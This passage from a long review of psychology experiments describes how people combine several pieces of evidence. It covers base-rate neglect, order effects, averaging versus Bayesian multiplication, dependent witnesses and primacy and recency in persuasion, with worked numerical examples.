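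Agreeing signals could distinguish multiplying from averaging. If both signals in the easier task point to failure, multiplying gives a 4.2 per cent chance of success, while any average lies between 15 and 20 per cent. In the 2024 version, Agranov and Reshidi sorted participants into three types by their answers to both agreeing and conflicting signals. The simultaneous format had the largest share of people closest to the Bayesian type. However, someone who averaged with equal weights would also have been assigned to that type, because the other two types centred on answering 50 per cent to everything and on following only the last piece of information.

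### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect is easiest to see when the prior is how common something is. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time. A positive result then means only a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. When asked for this chance, people often give an answer close to 99 per cent.

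The easier project task uses the figures from a classic demonstration of the bias by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A participant who ignored the stated prior would answer 80 per cent. The average answer of 63.8 per cent is 58 per cent of the way from the correct answer to 80 per cent, and the corresponding figure in the harder task is 63 per cent. In an experiment by Esponda and colleagues with the same figures, answers began at about 64 per cent and fell only slowly despite ample feedback. Larger payments have made little difference to the bias in other studies.

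Presenting the same information as two simultaneous signals removed the bias from the average in the easier task, and did so from the first round. To find out why, Agranov and Reshidi compared the stated prior with a first signal of the same strength. The averages did not differ significantly in either task, so it mattered little whether the early information came as a statistic or as a signal. Timing accounted for 86 per cent of the error in the easier task and 78 per cent in the harder one. The difficulty of combining the signals accounted for a further 27 per cent in the harder task. (These add up to more than 100 because the stated prior did slightly better there than the signal.)

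On this evidence, much of the apparent disregard for statistics could be a disregard for whatever information came first. Two points weaken this conclusion. First, a stated prior comes "first" only in a loose sense, since participants still know it when they judge the signal. Second, the 2024 analysis found a difference between the formats even though their averages were equal. People who followed only the latest information did so in both formats, but the others gave less extreme answers when the early information came as a signal.

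A person who neglects the base rate once might neglect it again at every step of a sequence, which would explain the recency effect that Ashinoff and colleagues found with coloured beads. They paired each series of eight beads with its mirror image, and the effect was stronger when the beads of the majority colour were more concentrated at one end.

### Four signals in a row

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested order independence and prior sufficiency with decks of cards. Participants tried to work out which of two decks they were drawing from, one with mostly blue cards and one with mostly orange. The majority colour made up 60 per cent of each deck in some groups and 80 per cent in others. They drew four cards, putting each one back, and stated their belief about which deck it was after every draw. The screen showed all the cards drawn so far, but not the participant's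 earlier answers.

With the 60 per cent decks, a person who sees two blue cards and one orange card should be 60 per cent sure that they come from the blue deck, whatever their order. On average, answers were about 9 points lower when the orange card came last than when it came earlier. Whether it came first or second changed the average answer by only 0.2 points. The same pattern appeared with three blue cards and one orange card, where answers were about 10 points lower when the orange card came last.

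A constant discount on earlier beliefs does not produce this pattern. In the Grether model, with an exponent of 0.8 on the prior, the beliefs after three cards would be 62, 58 and 54 per cent when the orange card came first, second and third. The belief would fall by four points each time the orange card moved one place later, whereas in Sarnoff's data the whole drop occurred when it moved from second to third.

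Most of the order effect came from a minority of participants. Sarnoff sorted participants by their answers and found that 14 of 47 people with the 60 per cent decks, and 11 of 48 with the 80 per cent decks, overreacted to a conflicting card. The rest showed almost no order effect. After three blue cards and then an orange one, the minority with the 60 per cent decks gave answers averaging 38 points lower than when the orange card had come earlier. They often favoured the orange deck, although most of the cards were blue. One more blue card brought their beliefs back up. Sarnoff reports that Kieren and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a comparison between groups, where people overreacted to a signal that broke a streak, then returned roughly to their earlier beliefs at the next signal.

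If the resident reacts in this way, a doubtful report after two favourable ones would strongly affect the answer they gave a pollster that evening, but would have very little effect once another favourable report had appeared. A single measurement straight after the surprising report would overstate its lasting effect.

Between a quarter and a third of people showed order effects, which is probably lower than the share in the population at large. Sarnoff excluded anyone who made certain mistakes in at least half of their decisions, which reduced the two groups with even priors from 60 people each to 47 and 48. One of those mistakes was answering as if the latest card were the only evidence, and Agranov and Reshidi's results suggest that people who do this produce much of the recency. Signals of equal strength are also easier to handle, because a blue card and an orange card cancel out.

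### Does the current belief contain everything?

To test prior sufficiency, Sarnoff gave the same participants a second task, in which they saw one card for each of a series of stated priors, mostly spaced five percentage points apart. Suppose a participant reached 70 per cent after two blue cards in the first task and moved to 82 per cent after a third. In the second task, that participant would be given a prior of 70 per cent and shown one blue card. Bayes' rule gives 78 per cent in both cases. A participant who follows another rule may give a different figure, but prior sufficiency still requires the same answer in both tasks.

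Beliefs reported in the sequence did not match those formed from the stated prior. When the latest card agreed with the majority, beliefs in the 60 per cent groups were 3.8 points higher in the sequence than from the stated prior after three cards, and 6.9 points higher after four. With the 80 per cent decks, the gaps were 4.1 and 13.6 points. Some gaps reached about 15 points, roughly the effect of an additional card. People whose answers showed no order effect also failed the test, so giving the same answer in every order does not mean that a person updates one step at a time.

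The result is a serious problem for the sequential model because the test does not assume a particular formula for updating beliefs. A person might discount the prior, overreact to every card or apply a confirmation filter based on the current belief. These rules all form a new belief from only the current belief and the new message, so they predict identical answers in the two tasks, unlike an average that also keeps count of past signals.

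A defender of the sequential model could reply that people hold stronger beliefs than they report. Someone who says 70 but privately feels closer to 75 would go further from there than from a stated 70. Sarnoff's second test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Other groups were given a prior of 60 per cent instead of a first blue card, then saw the same remaining cards. Sarnoff compared them with people who had answered exactly 60 per cent after drawing that first card. After sequences with three blue cards and one orange, the people who had drawn every card themselves were 4 to 9 points more confident, but there was no gap when the cards cancelled out.

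Sarnoff attributes this to people judging the cards as a set. With these decks, only the difference between the numbers of blue and orange cards matters under Bayes' rule, so two blue cards and one orange card should lead to the same answer as one blue card. But when the difference was the same, participants gave answers 4 to 10 points higher later in a sequence, after more cards had accumulated. This remained true after Sarnoff accounted for how each person updated from stated priors. The finding fits with Kang and colleagues' observation that people prefer to go back over past signals.

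Judging the cards as a set is closer to the integrative model, but the integrative formula does not describe participants' answers. After three blue cards and one orange from the 60 per cent decks, averaging the four normalised likelihoods with equal weights gives a belief of 55 per cent. Multiplying them gives 69.2 per cent, close to the participants' average answer of 68.7. Participants seem to have returned to all the evidence, as in the integrative model, but combined it cumulatively, as in multiplication. They saw the cards one at a time throughout and had to answer after each one.

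Sarnoff compared beliefs formed from a sequence with beliefs formed from a stated prior, but showed nobody all four cards at once. Showing the whole set might change nothing, if people already treat a sequence as a set, or it might remove the overreaction to a final conflicting card. Agranov and Reshidi did compare showing signals in sequence with showing them together, but they used only two signals. Their finding that a stated prior and a first signal lead to similar averages does not contradict Sarnoff's, because the differences in Sarnoff's experiment were small after two cards and grew as more arrived.

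### Evidence that agrees

Multiplying and averaging differ most when several sources support the same conclusion. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) described a genetic trait that 1 per cent of newborns have. The trait is present in 70 per cent of babies who test positive on test A and 20 per cent of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent among babies with the trait and among babies without it. They asked how likely a baby who tests positive on both is to have the trait.

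The answer is 98.3 per cent. Test A raises the odds from 1/99 to 7/3, a factor of 231, and Test B raises them from 1/99 to 1/4, a factor of about 25. Applying both factors to 1/99 gives odds of about 58 to 1. Raising a probability from 1 to 20 per cent takes strong evidence, though Test B looks weak because most babies who test positive on it do not have the trait.

In a survey of students at New York University and the University of East Anglia, the question described the trait as affecting "a very small proportion" of newborns, so any answer of at least 91 per cent counted as correct. Only 3 per cent of the 93 respondents gave such an answer. A fifth gave the average of the two figures, 45 per cent. Another 14 per cent gave the larger figure, 70 per cent. The same share multiplied the two figures to get 14 per cent, so they rated the trait as less likely after two positive tests than after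 either test alone. Only a fifth gave an answer above 70 per cent.

When the figures were 80 and 60 per cent, 27 per cent of respondents averaged them. The share was the same when the question was about students going on to graduate school rather than about newborns. Another group judged two pairs of results, and about 60 per cent of them used the same simple formula for both, which means that many of the answers reflect a method rather than a guess. Respondents were not paid for accuracy, which could have made them careless. But Piccione and Rubinstein wanted only to show that these rules are common, and they warn against reading the percentages as estimates for any wider population.

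A single question contained all the information, so the format was simultaneous, and averaging was the most common identifiable rule. Respondents averaged beliefs that already included the base rate, whereas Sobkowicz's formula for the integrative model averages likelihoods and then applies the prior. With normalised likelihoods, equal weights and a 1 per cent prior, the formula would give about 31 per cent instead of 45. The two kinds of averaging give the same result when the prior is even, as it is in most urn experiments, so those experiments cannot distinguish between them.

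The wording of Piccione and Rubinstein's question may have encouraged averaging. Their respondents saw two conclusions, "70 per cent" and "20 per cent", and had to infer the strength of the evidence behind each. Sarnoff's participants, by contrast, saw cards and knew how often each deck would produce them. Two friends who estimate how likely the bypass would be to help are also giving conclusions rather than evidence.

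Piccione and Rubinstein also worked out how averaging would affect a group. In one model, each newcomer to a society receives a private signal about which of two states is true, hears one existing member's opinion, and averages the two beliefs. If private signals are wrong a third of the time, the probabilities people assign to a state end up spread between one third and two thirds, and a third of the population considers the wrong state more likely. The spread never narrows, however many newcomers arrive. If everyone used Bayes' rule, a society whose members were all certain of the truth could stay that way.

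In another example, two jurors must both vote guilty to convict. The initial probability of guilt is 10 per cent, and each juror receives private evidence that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. One incriminating piece of evidence raises the probability of guilt to 50 per cent, and two raise it to 90 per cent, just above the jurors' standard for conviction. A juror's vote matters only if the other juror votes guilty, so a Bayesian juror considers what both pieces of evidence would imply together. Two such jurors convict 81 per cent of guilty defendants and 1 per cent of innocent ones. Jurors who instead average two beliefs of 50 per cent stay at 50 per cent and never convict.

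### Larger samples, all at once or one by one

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards studied conservatism, the tendency to change a belief less than Bayes' rule requires. He found that people showed less conservatism when they judged items one by one than when they judged a whole sample together. Edwards concluded that people understand what each item means but fail to combine the items properly.

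Sommer and Hemmer (2024), in *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating*, returned to this difference with two jars of marbles. One jar was 70 per cent orange and the other 70 per cent blue, and a coin flip decided which to draw from. Participants saw 8 orange and 4 blue marbles, either all together or one at a time. The four extra orange marbles multiply the odds of the mostly orange jar by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, which raises its probability from 50 to 97 per cent. A conservative person who responded as if the odds were multiplied by only the cube root of that number, about 3, would reach 76 per cent.

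Sommer and Hemmer propose that people use different mental processes for the two formats. Updating on a single marble would be fast, automatic and roughly Bayesian, while assessing a whole sample would require deliberate reasoning and a choice of strategy. Their model compares five strategies: following Bayes' rule, following a conservative version of it, keeping the prior, answering 50 per cent and guessing at random. If they are right, the average answer to the full sample could look mildly conservative even if hardly anyone was, because it would combine answers from people who calculated with answers from people who gave up.

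One-by-one presentation helped in Edwards's experiments and hurt in most of Agranov and Reshidi's, but the kinds of evidence differed. A sample of marbles with a clear majority justifies a large change of belief, and seeing the marbles one at a time gives people more chances to make that change. When two signals conflict, people should compromise between them, but seeing them separately leads people to give the last one too much weight. Simultaneous presentation therefore has no general advantage. It protects against recency when sources disagree, but it may leave people too cautious when many sources agree.

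### What the tasks leave out

All these experiments give participants the strength of the evidence, or the figures needed to work it out. The resident, by contrast, has to estimate how often the local station is right, and may change that estimate when the national programme disagrees. Participants are also told, or can see, that the signals are independent, whereas three programmes may have relied on the same traffic study. If so, someone who averages the reports might come closer to the truth than someone who multiplies them. Averaging counts as a mistake in the experiments because the signals are independent by design.

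Few people care which deck an experimenter chose, so participants have little motive to filter the evidence. The tasks also last only minutes, and earlier signals usually stay on the screen. The results can therefore show that recency occurs without forgetting, but not how much forgetting would add to it over three evenings of news.

People given the same signals can err in opposite directions depending on the question they are asked. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Yucheng Liang and coauthors found that participants reacted too little to signals when judging which underlying state was true, and too much when forecasting future outcomes. Most of this gap came from people using a different shortcut for each question. The urn and project tasks are almost entirely about underlying states, and so is the question of whether the bypass is a good idea. A resident trying to predict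 next year's traffic is making a forecast, and might overreact to a report that a resident judging the bypass itself underrates.

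## Experiments on testimony and advice from several people

When the evidence is what other people say, the resident has to judge how often each reporter is right and whether the reporters found things out for themselves or copied one another.

Suppose two reporters, each right 80 per cent of the time, both say that the bypass would cut traffic. If they worked independently, a resident who started at 50 per cent should now be 94 per cent sure. If both repeat one wire story, the second report would match the first whether the story was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the resident's belief should stay at 80 per cent. Averaging the two reports is therefore correct when sources overlap completely, while multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

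Often the resident will not know whether the second reporter copied the first. If copying and independence are equally likely, the probability of hearing both reports is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12 if it is false. The odds are 6 to 1, a belief of 86 per cent, which neither multiplying nor averaging would give. The agreement also raises the probability of copying from 50 to 60 per cent, because copiers always agree, while independent reporters of this accuracy agree only 68 per cent of the time.

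### Witnesses who heard earlier witnesses

Dependence is harder to judge when a witness has their own evidence but has also heard what others said. Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, studied this case with a social version of the urn task. One urn held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, in a ratio of 5 to 1. Several fictional friends each drew a ball that the participant could not see and guessed which urn it came from. The friends sat behind separate doors in the independent condition, while in the sequential condition each friend heard the earlier guesses.

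Suppose each friend names the more probable urn, and goes by their own ball if the evidence is balanced. In the sequential condition, if the first two friends both say "red", they must both have drawn red balls. A third friend who has heard them will say "red" even after drawing a blue ball, so the third guess and all later ones add no evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Five friends who agree in sequence therefore justify odds of only 25 to 1 for the red urn, compared with 3,125 to 1 for five independent friends. If the participant then draws a blue ball, the probability of the red urn falls to 83 per cent after the sequential guesses but stays above 99 per cent after the independent ones. In the Bayesian model that Xie and Hayes tested, later guesses lose their value more gradually, but sequential agreement should still count for less than independent agreement.

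In the first experiment, 336 people heard three, five or seven friends agree. They rated the two urns after every guess, and again after drawing a ball of the opposite colour. Their beliefs moved in the right direction each time, but by about the same amount in the sequential and independent conditions. A follow-up with 195 people checked whether they had understood the set-up. In the sequential condition, 46 per cent could say who had heard what, compared with 79 per cent in the independent condition. Even among those who answered correctly, beliefs did not differ between the conditions.

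Someone could miss the distinction by trusting dependent witnesses too much or independent ones too little. Participants' ratings were closer to the model in the sequential condition, so their main error was to learn too little from independent witnesses. This resembles the conservatism that Edwards found with samples of balls. It may also be sensible, because in everyday life, sources that seem separate often share information.

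A second experiment, with 194 people, added practice draws, a bonus for accuracy and a response scale better suited to extreme odds. Participants still did not give independent witnesses more weight. When seven friends all agreed, participants changed their judgements less if the friends were independent than if they had heard one another. Xie and Hayes suspect that participants found so much agreement suspicious, although seven draws from such an urn will all show the majority colour 28 per cent of the time.

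The third experiment suggests that people disagree about what makes good evidence, which the averages do not show. After an explanation of the two kinds of testimony, 38.5 per cent of 200 participants said that independent testimony was stronger, 36.5 per cent chose sequential testimony and 25 per cent thought them equal. Those who preferred independent testimony often mentioned bias, while those who preferred sequential testimony often said that later friends had more information to go on. The last friend, taken alone, does know more than any single independent friend, but it is a mistake to count all the earlier guesses as well.

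Only the people who preferred independent testimony went on to give it more weight, and they did so with five friends but not with three. The explanation may have taught some of them the principle, so the experiment cannot show how many people would apply it unprompted. Xie and Hayes report that Pilditch and colleagues found a similar split in opinion when they asked about two investigators who both concluded that a plane had been sabotaged. Just under half of participants thought the reports were stronger if neither investigator had seen the other's, and about 40 per cent saw no difference.

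### Dependence that people notice

People do better when the later sources add no information. Xie and Hayes describe work by Mercier and Miton in which participants did not judge a colleague less competent after hearing more retellings of the same mistake. In 2018 experiments that Xie and Hayes extended, Whalen and colleagues also found that participants gave less weight to three friends who had all looked at the same ball than to three who had each drawn their own.

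The evidence for subtler cases is weaker. In *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2020) asked participants to act as political consultants and recommend one of two candidates in each of three cities. Participants first saw some evidence of their own, then saw the beliefs of three local voters together, as curves that showed each voter's opinion and certainty. Two locals put their support for one candidate at about 83 per cent, and the third was almost neutral, at 53 per cent. In one city the locals had formed their views independently, in another each had learned from the one before, and in the third they had all attended the same town-hall meeting.

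When each local had learned from the one before, the last one's belief already contained the others' information. An ideal participant would follow only the last local, who was the almost neutral one, and end at 53 per cent. With independent locals, the ideal answer was 69 per cent. The 74 participants in the analysis averaged 65 and 67 per cent respectively. Fränken and colleagues conclude that people distinguish dependent from independent sources, but the difference was a small fraction of the ideal one and was statistically significant on only one of their four measures of belief change. Participants also remained far less certain than the calculation justified, so they treated the locals as weak evidence in every city.

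People who recognise that independence is valuable may still not use it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire that was equally likely to be an accident or arson. An expert called Eric reported arson after examining an oily rag. Two more experts were available. Robert had read Eric's report, and Jimmy had not. The experiment varied whether the two worked for Eric's company, examined the same evidence as he did, and agreed with him.

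Most participants preferred to consult Jimmy. The preference disappeared only when both experts came from other companies and examined other evidence, which suggests that people thought those differences could make up for an expert having read Eric's report. But Madsen and colleagues found that when participants read the reports, Jimmy's did not change their beliefs more than Robert's did. The design may have hidden a difference, because everyone read Robert's report before Jimmy's and then had to imagine that they had seen only Eric's and Jimmy's. This is difficult, and participants who could not disregard Robert's report would have judged Jimmy's as a third opinion.

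### One group or several individuals

In older work on persuasion, people responded strongly to dependence among sources even though nobody had explained it to them. *Homogeneity of Jurors* (Wilder, 1978) describes two 1977 experiments in which participants watched a video of people giving their opinions. The arguments stayed the same, but the descriptions of the speakers changed. Six speakers were most persuasive when described as three pairs, less so as two groups of three, and least so as a single group of six.

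Wilder then tested the idea with a mock jury. 144 students read about a child burned in a fire started by a vaporiser, in an account that favoured the parents' claim against the manufacturer. All the students then heard the same recording of eight jurors blaming the mother, each with different arguments. Wilder told some students that the jurors all had the same race and type of occupation, and told others that the jurors came from two or four such categories. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 12.

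| Description of the eight jurors | Mother's responsibility | Jurors' independence |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Two categories | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Four categories | 9.8 | 9.6 |

When all the jurors belonged to one category, it made little difference which one, so prejudice against one kind of juror cannot explain the result. The jurors heard one another in every condition, so they were no more independent when they came from four categories. But it was then harder for students to explain the jurors' agreement by a shared outlook instead of the facts of the case. Variety might still have persuaded students for another reason, such as by suggesting that the jury was fair.

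In a second study, Wilder showed 30 people a video of a varied jury of 16. Of these viewers, 18 blamed the mother, compared with 8 of 30 people who had only read about the case. Viewers who agreed with the jurors rated them as more independent than the other viewers did (7.9 against 6.4). Belief in the jurors' independence could have persuaded them, but people may also be more likely to see others as independent when they already agree with them.

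In the 1980s the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty studied what they called the multiple-source effect. Three speakers who each gave one strong argument persuaded people more than one speaker who gave all three. The advantage disappeared when the speakers were said to have worked as a committee. Harkins and Petty proposed that people think harder about arguments that seem to have been developed independently. If so, weak arguments should persuade less when they come from several speakers. If people simply counted independent opinions, even weak arguments should persuade more. Under either explanation, the resident's three friends may persuade the resident less if they seem to be one group with one view.

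### Judging the claim and the source together

A report can change what a person thinks of its source as well as of the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann described a simple model of this in 2003. A reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 30 per cent, and each source has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. If the sources are independent and all assert the claim, Bayes' rule gives these percentages:

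| | Before any report | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | 30 | 56 | 79 | 92 |
| Belief that the first source is reliable | 50 | 38 | 53 | 61 |

The first source to make an unlikely claim initially loses credibility, because unreliable sources make such claims more often than reliable ones do. When other sources agree, the claim becomes more probable and the first source regains credibility.

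Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found this pattern in two experiments with 100 people each. In one scenario, participants initially thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that the British stock market would crash within six months. Three economists then said, one at a time, that they were certain it would. After the first prediction, participants thought a crash more likely but the economist less reliable. Their trust in the first economist rose again as the others agreed. In a second scenario, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow. Participants already thought this about 80 per cent likely, and their trust in the first biologist changed little.

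The sequential model can accommodate these changes, but only if the posterior passed from one step to the next is a joint belief about the claim and all the sources. In the example, every report from a new source multiplies the odds of the claim by 3, so a person could reach the right answer by updating only their belief about the claim. To revise their estimate of the first source's reliability, however, they must also remember who said what.

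In the first experiment, participants learned after the third report that all the experts had attended the same school. In the crash scenario, belief fell, particularly if the school had a poor reputation. In the salmon scenario, belief fell only if the school had a poor reputation. In the second experiment, participants learned whether the experts had attended the same school or different ones, but not how good the schools were. Belief and trust fell in both scenarios when the experts had attended the same school, but not when they had attended different ones. However, the crash scenario result comes from testing the two groups separately, and a direct comparison did not establish a difference between them.

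The lower belief agrees with the Bovens–Hartmann model. If three sources are either all reliable or all unreliable, three reports raise the belief in the example to 79 per cent instead of 92. The lower trust is harder to explain, because this version of the model gives a higher chance that the sources are reliable, 71 per cent instead of 61. Participants may have taken a shared school as a bad sign. The announcement also came just before the question, which began by reminding them of the connection. A viewer who is never told that two programmes used the same traffic study would have to notice it without help.

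### Several opinions at once

When opinions arrive together, people can compare them with one another and with their own. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (Molleman, Tump and colleagues, 2020), 95 people looked at pictures of animal groups for six seconds and estimated how many animals there were. They then saw three earlier participants' estimates beside their own and could change their answer. The main conditions varied only the spacing of the three peer estimates. All three lay on the same side of the participant's estimate, in the direction of the true number, and their average was always the same distance from the participant's estimate.

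| The three peers' estimates | Average shift towards the peers' mean (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Close together | 42 |
| Spread evenly | 29 |
| Two fairly near the participant's, one far away | 37 |
| One near the participant's, two far away | 28 |

If participants had given their own estimate and the three peers' estimates equal weight, they would have moved 75 per cent of the way to the peers' average in every condition. They moved much less, and least when one peer nearly agreed with them, because that peer's agreement reduced the influence of the other two. Suppose a person guesses 100 and sees estimates of 105, 142 and 143, which average 130. A shift of 28 per cent takes the person to about 108. Estimates of 125, 130 and 135 have the same average, but a shift of 42 per cent takes the person to about 113.

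In separate rounds, participants saw four peers' estimates without seeing the picture, so they had no estimate of their own. Their answers were close to the average of the four, with somewhat more weight on estimates that were near one another. People therefore seem to discount peers' estimates mostly because they have already made their own. Molleman and colleagues explained the main results with a model in which people sometimes keep their estimate and otherwise compromise in a way that favours peers who agree with them or with one another. Participants differed widely, from those who almost always compromised to those who never changed their estimate.

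Participants could favor peers who agreed with them by applying a confirmation filter to one estimate at a time, but favoring peers who agreed with one another requires some comparison between sources, which is easiest when they appear together. Molleman and colleagues never presented the same three estimates in sequence, so their experiment does not show how much seeing them together contributed. They also gave participants no feedback, so participants had little reason to think the peers were better judges than themselves.

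In experiments by Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), participants judged people from descriptions by sources who had known them for different lengths of time. A more credible source had more influence and reduced the influence of the other source. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) describe a related pattern in judgments of used cars, people and numbers, where each piece of information had less effect when there were more pieces. Both findings fit an average with relative weights, as in the integrative model. In a plain sum, one source's contribution would not depend on the others. Multiplying likelihoods can produce a similar pattern on a probability scale, since a report that raises a belief from 50 to 80 per cent would raise a belief of 80 per cent only to 94. However, that explanation applies less naturally to ratings of how likeable someone is.

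A tally goes further than showing opinions together, because it leaves out the individuals. Suppose 3 people say that the bypass would cut traffic and 1 disagrees, or that 30 say so and 10 disagree. If each person is independently right 80 per cent of the time, multiplying the likelihoods gives the claim a probability of 94 per cent with the small group and near certainty with the large one. Averaging the normalised likelihoods gives 65 per cent for both. A third approach treats the votes as a sample and estimates how the wider population would divide. With a flat prior, the estimated share of yes votes is (yes votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), or 67 per cent for the small group and 74 per cent for the large one. If the resident takes this share as the probability of the claim, the belief stays near the proportion of yes votes but becomes firmer as the group grows. When people see how an independent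 jury divided on trivia questions, their average answers follow this pattern quite well, although many individuals use simpler rules.

### One source after another

People who ask for advice one piece at a time may not update their beliefs after each piece. When they can keep sampling other people's estimates before giving a final answer, a compromise between their own first estimate and all the advice together can predict that answer better than step-by-step Bayesian updating. This is only weak evidence for the integrative model, because the model that fits best varies from question to question for nearly every participant. Participants also usually don't report their beliefs along the way, so researchers have to infer the steps.

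*How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight people give to each position in a sequence of sources when the reliability of every source is stated. Participants scrolled past six red or blue squares. Each square was one source's prediction of the correct colour, and a percentage above it showed how often that source was right. Participants chose a colour only after the sixth square. The five online experiments had between 23 and 32 participants each. In the first three, the first source had on average 27.5 per cent less weight than the last. In the other two, which also asked participants how much a source had influenced them, the difference was 21.1 per cent.

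This is a mild recency effect. If the first and last sources are both 65 per cent reliable and disagree, and the other four cancel out, a person who discounts the first by 27.5 per cent gives the colour it reported a probability of 46 per cent instead of 50. In the Grether model, an exponent of about 0.94 on the prior at each step would produce the same discount. The size of the discount is uncertain, since it varied from 11 to 40 per cent between experiments, and allowing for order clearly improved the predictions in only three of the five.

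Participants also misused the stated reliabilities. A source that is right half the time carries no information, but participants leaned towards its colour as if it were right 54 to 62 per cent of the time. Neither model predicts this error, because multiplying likelihoods would give such a source no weight and averaging them would pull the belief towards 50 per cent. Participants also gave too little weight to sources that were usually wrong. A source that is right 35 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 65 per cent of the time if the person reverses its predictions. The sources were coloured squares, so these errors cannot reflect loyalty or dislike, which might affect how people treat real speakers.

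Because Ota and colleagues asked for only one answer, the recency effect cannot come from participants committing to an opinion after each source. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for a short series with one final answer, unless the task is complex enough to make people update as they go. Combining six predictions with different reliabilities might be complex enough, but the model includes no criterion for deciding this in advance.

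## Experiments on the order and grouping of messages

Suppose the resident receives two leaflets about the bypass, one from its supporters and one from its opponents. For about a century, psychologists have studied whether the leaflet a person reads first has more influence. Since nobody can calculate the correct belief about the bypass, researchers give the same texts to different groups in opposite orders. If the groups end up with different beliefs, order is the likely cause, even if one leaflet's arguments are much stronger than the other's.

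In 1925 Frederick Lund had college students read a document on one side of a controversial issue and then one on the other side. The first document had more influence whichever position it took, and Lund called this the law of primacy in persuasion. Psychologists generally accepted the law until 1950, when Cromwell found that later arguments had more influence. Carl Hovland's group at Yale then studied the question. Steven Smith recounts in *Primacy/Recency Effects* that many studies from this period found primacy, but others found recency or no order effect.

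Part of the disagreement may come from how much people already knew. In 1961 Robert Lana gave some participants a long talk about an unfamiliar topic, others a short talk and others none. Twelve days later they heard arguments for and against. Those who had heard the long talk showed primacy, while those who had heard no talk showed recency. Sobkowicz's confirmation filter does not explain this difference, because it produces primacy even in an agent that starts with no opinion.

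### Delays between messages and before the question

Time is another possible explanation. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell edited the transcript of a trial over a defective vaporiser, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. They separately varied the delay between the two blocks and the delay between the second block and the participants' judgment. Each delay was either zero or one week.

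Miller and Campbell based their explanation on the forgetting curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose a text's influence has a fresh part and a lasting part. The fresh part is worth 50 points just after reading, 40 by the time the person has finished a second text, 5 after a week and 2 after two weeks. The lasting part is worth 50 points, but only 40 for a text read straight after another, because the first text interferes with the second. These invented numbers produce the pattern that Miller and Campbell found.

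| Delay between texts | Delay before judgment | Influence of first text | Influence of second text | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 | 90 | No order effect |
| None | One week | 55 | 45 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 55 | 100 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 52 | 55 | No order effect |

Forgetting alone would never favour the first text, because that text is always older. The primacy effect in the second row comes from interference, which becomes visible only after the fresh memories have gone.

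The account is flexible enough to fit four results easily, so it also needs support from data on what people remember. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* reports that participants who waited a week between the two sides remembered much more about the side they had heard last. But Smith notes that later evidence was not straightforward, and that memory alone did not predict persuasion well. Hastie and Park's distinction would lead us to expect this, since only verdicts built from memory should follow the forgetting curve.

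Allahverdyan and Galstyan describe a similar pattern across several kinds of experiment. Recency generally appears when the question comes soon after the last item, and primacy when it comes much later. Researchers usually attribute recency to short-term memory and primacy to long-term memory. Two pollsters could therefore find opposite order effects in the same town if one telephones residents an hour after the second leaflet and the other a week later.

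Memory also cannot explain why order affects good and bad news differently. In 2013 Garnefeld and Steinhoff sent people daily descriptions of an imaginary five-day hotel stay in which either the first or the last day was notably good or bad. A bad day lowered satisfaction more when it came last, but a good day raised satisfaction more when it came first. Forgetting should have weakened the first day's influence in both cases.

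### Blocks of arguments

Miller and Campbell grouped each side's arguments together, as leaflets do. In a conversation or a newspaper article, arguments for and against often alternate, and this alternation changes which order effect appears.

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, varied the order of two opposing messages and how personally relevant the topic was. They found that the first message had more influence (primacy) when the situation encouraged people to think carefully about the messages, and the second had more (recency) when it did not. In an earlier experiment, Haugtvedt and Petty had compared people high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, with people low in it. The first message persuaded both groups equally, but a weak opposing message then changed the minds of only those low in need for cognition. Careful thought about the first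 message seems to have given the other group opinions that could withstand a weak reply, though perhaps not a strong one.

In 2001 Petty, Tormala and colleagues tested whether the effect of message order depends on grouping. Participants read arguments for and against an imaginary exam policy. Some read them in labelled groups, one for each side, and others read them without such grouping. One study varied how relevant the policy was to participants, and another measured their need for cognition. People who were motivated to think were more prone to primacy than the others when the arguments were in labelled groups, and more prone to recency when they were not.

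A plausible reason is that a label shows a careful reader where one side's case ends, so the reader can form an opinion there and use it to judge the other side's arguments. Without labels, the reader has no obvious place to stop and may form an opinion only at the end, when the latest arguments are freshest in memory.

If this is right, people choose when to update, and the layout of a text influences that choice. In Sobkowicz's two models, the modeller makes the choice. Neither model predicts the reversal, even with a confirmation filter. In the sequential model, the filter produces primacy whether or not the arguments come in blocks. In the integrative model, it produces primacy if the agent updates once per block, and no order effect if the agent updates once on all the arguments. Some further process, such as fading memory or certainty, would have to produce the recency effect.

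More motivation does not always strengthen order effects. Smith reports that Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that both primacy and recency tend to shrink when people feel responsible for a judgment or think it important. Personal relevance could encourage people to think hard about each message as it arrives, which may strengthen a first impression, or to try to take account of everything, which may weaken it.

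### One page or several

The experiments described so far varied the order in which people read texts. To find out whether reading the texts one at a time matters, researchers also need a group that sees them all together.

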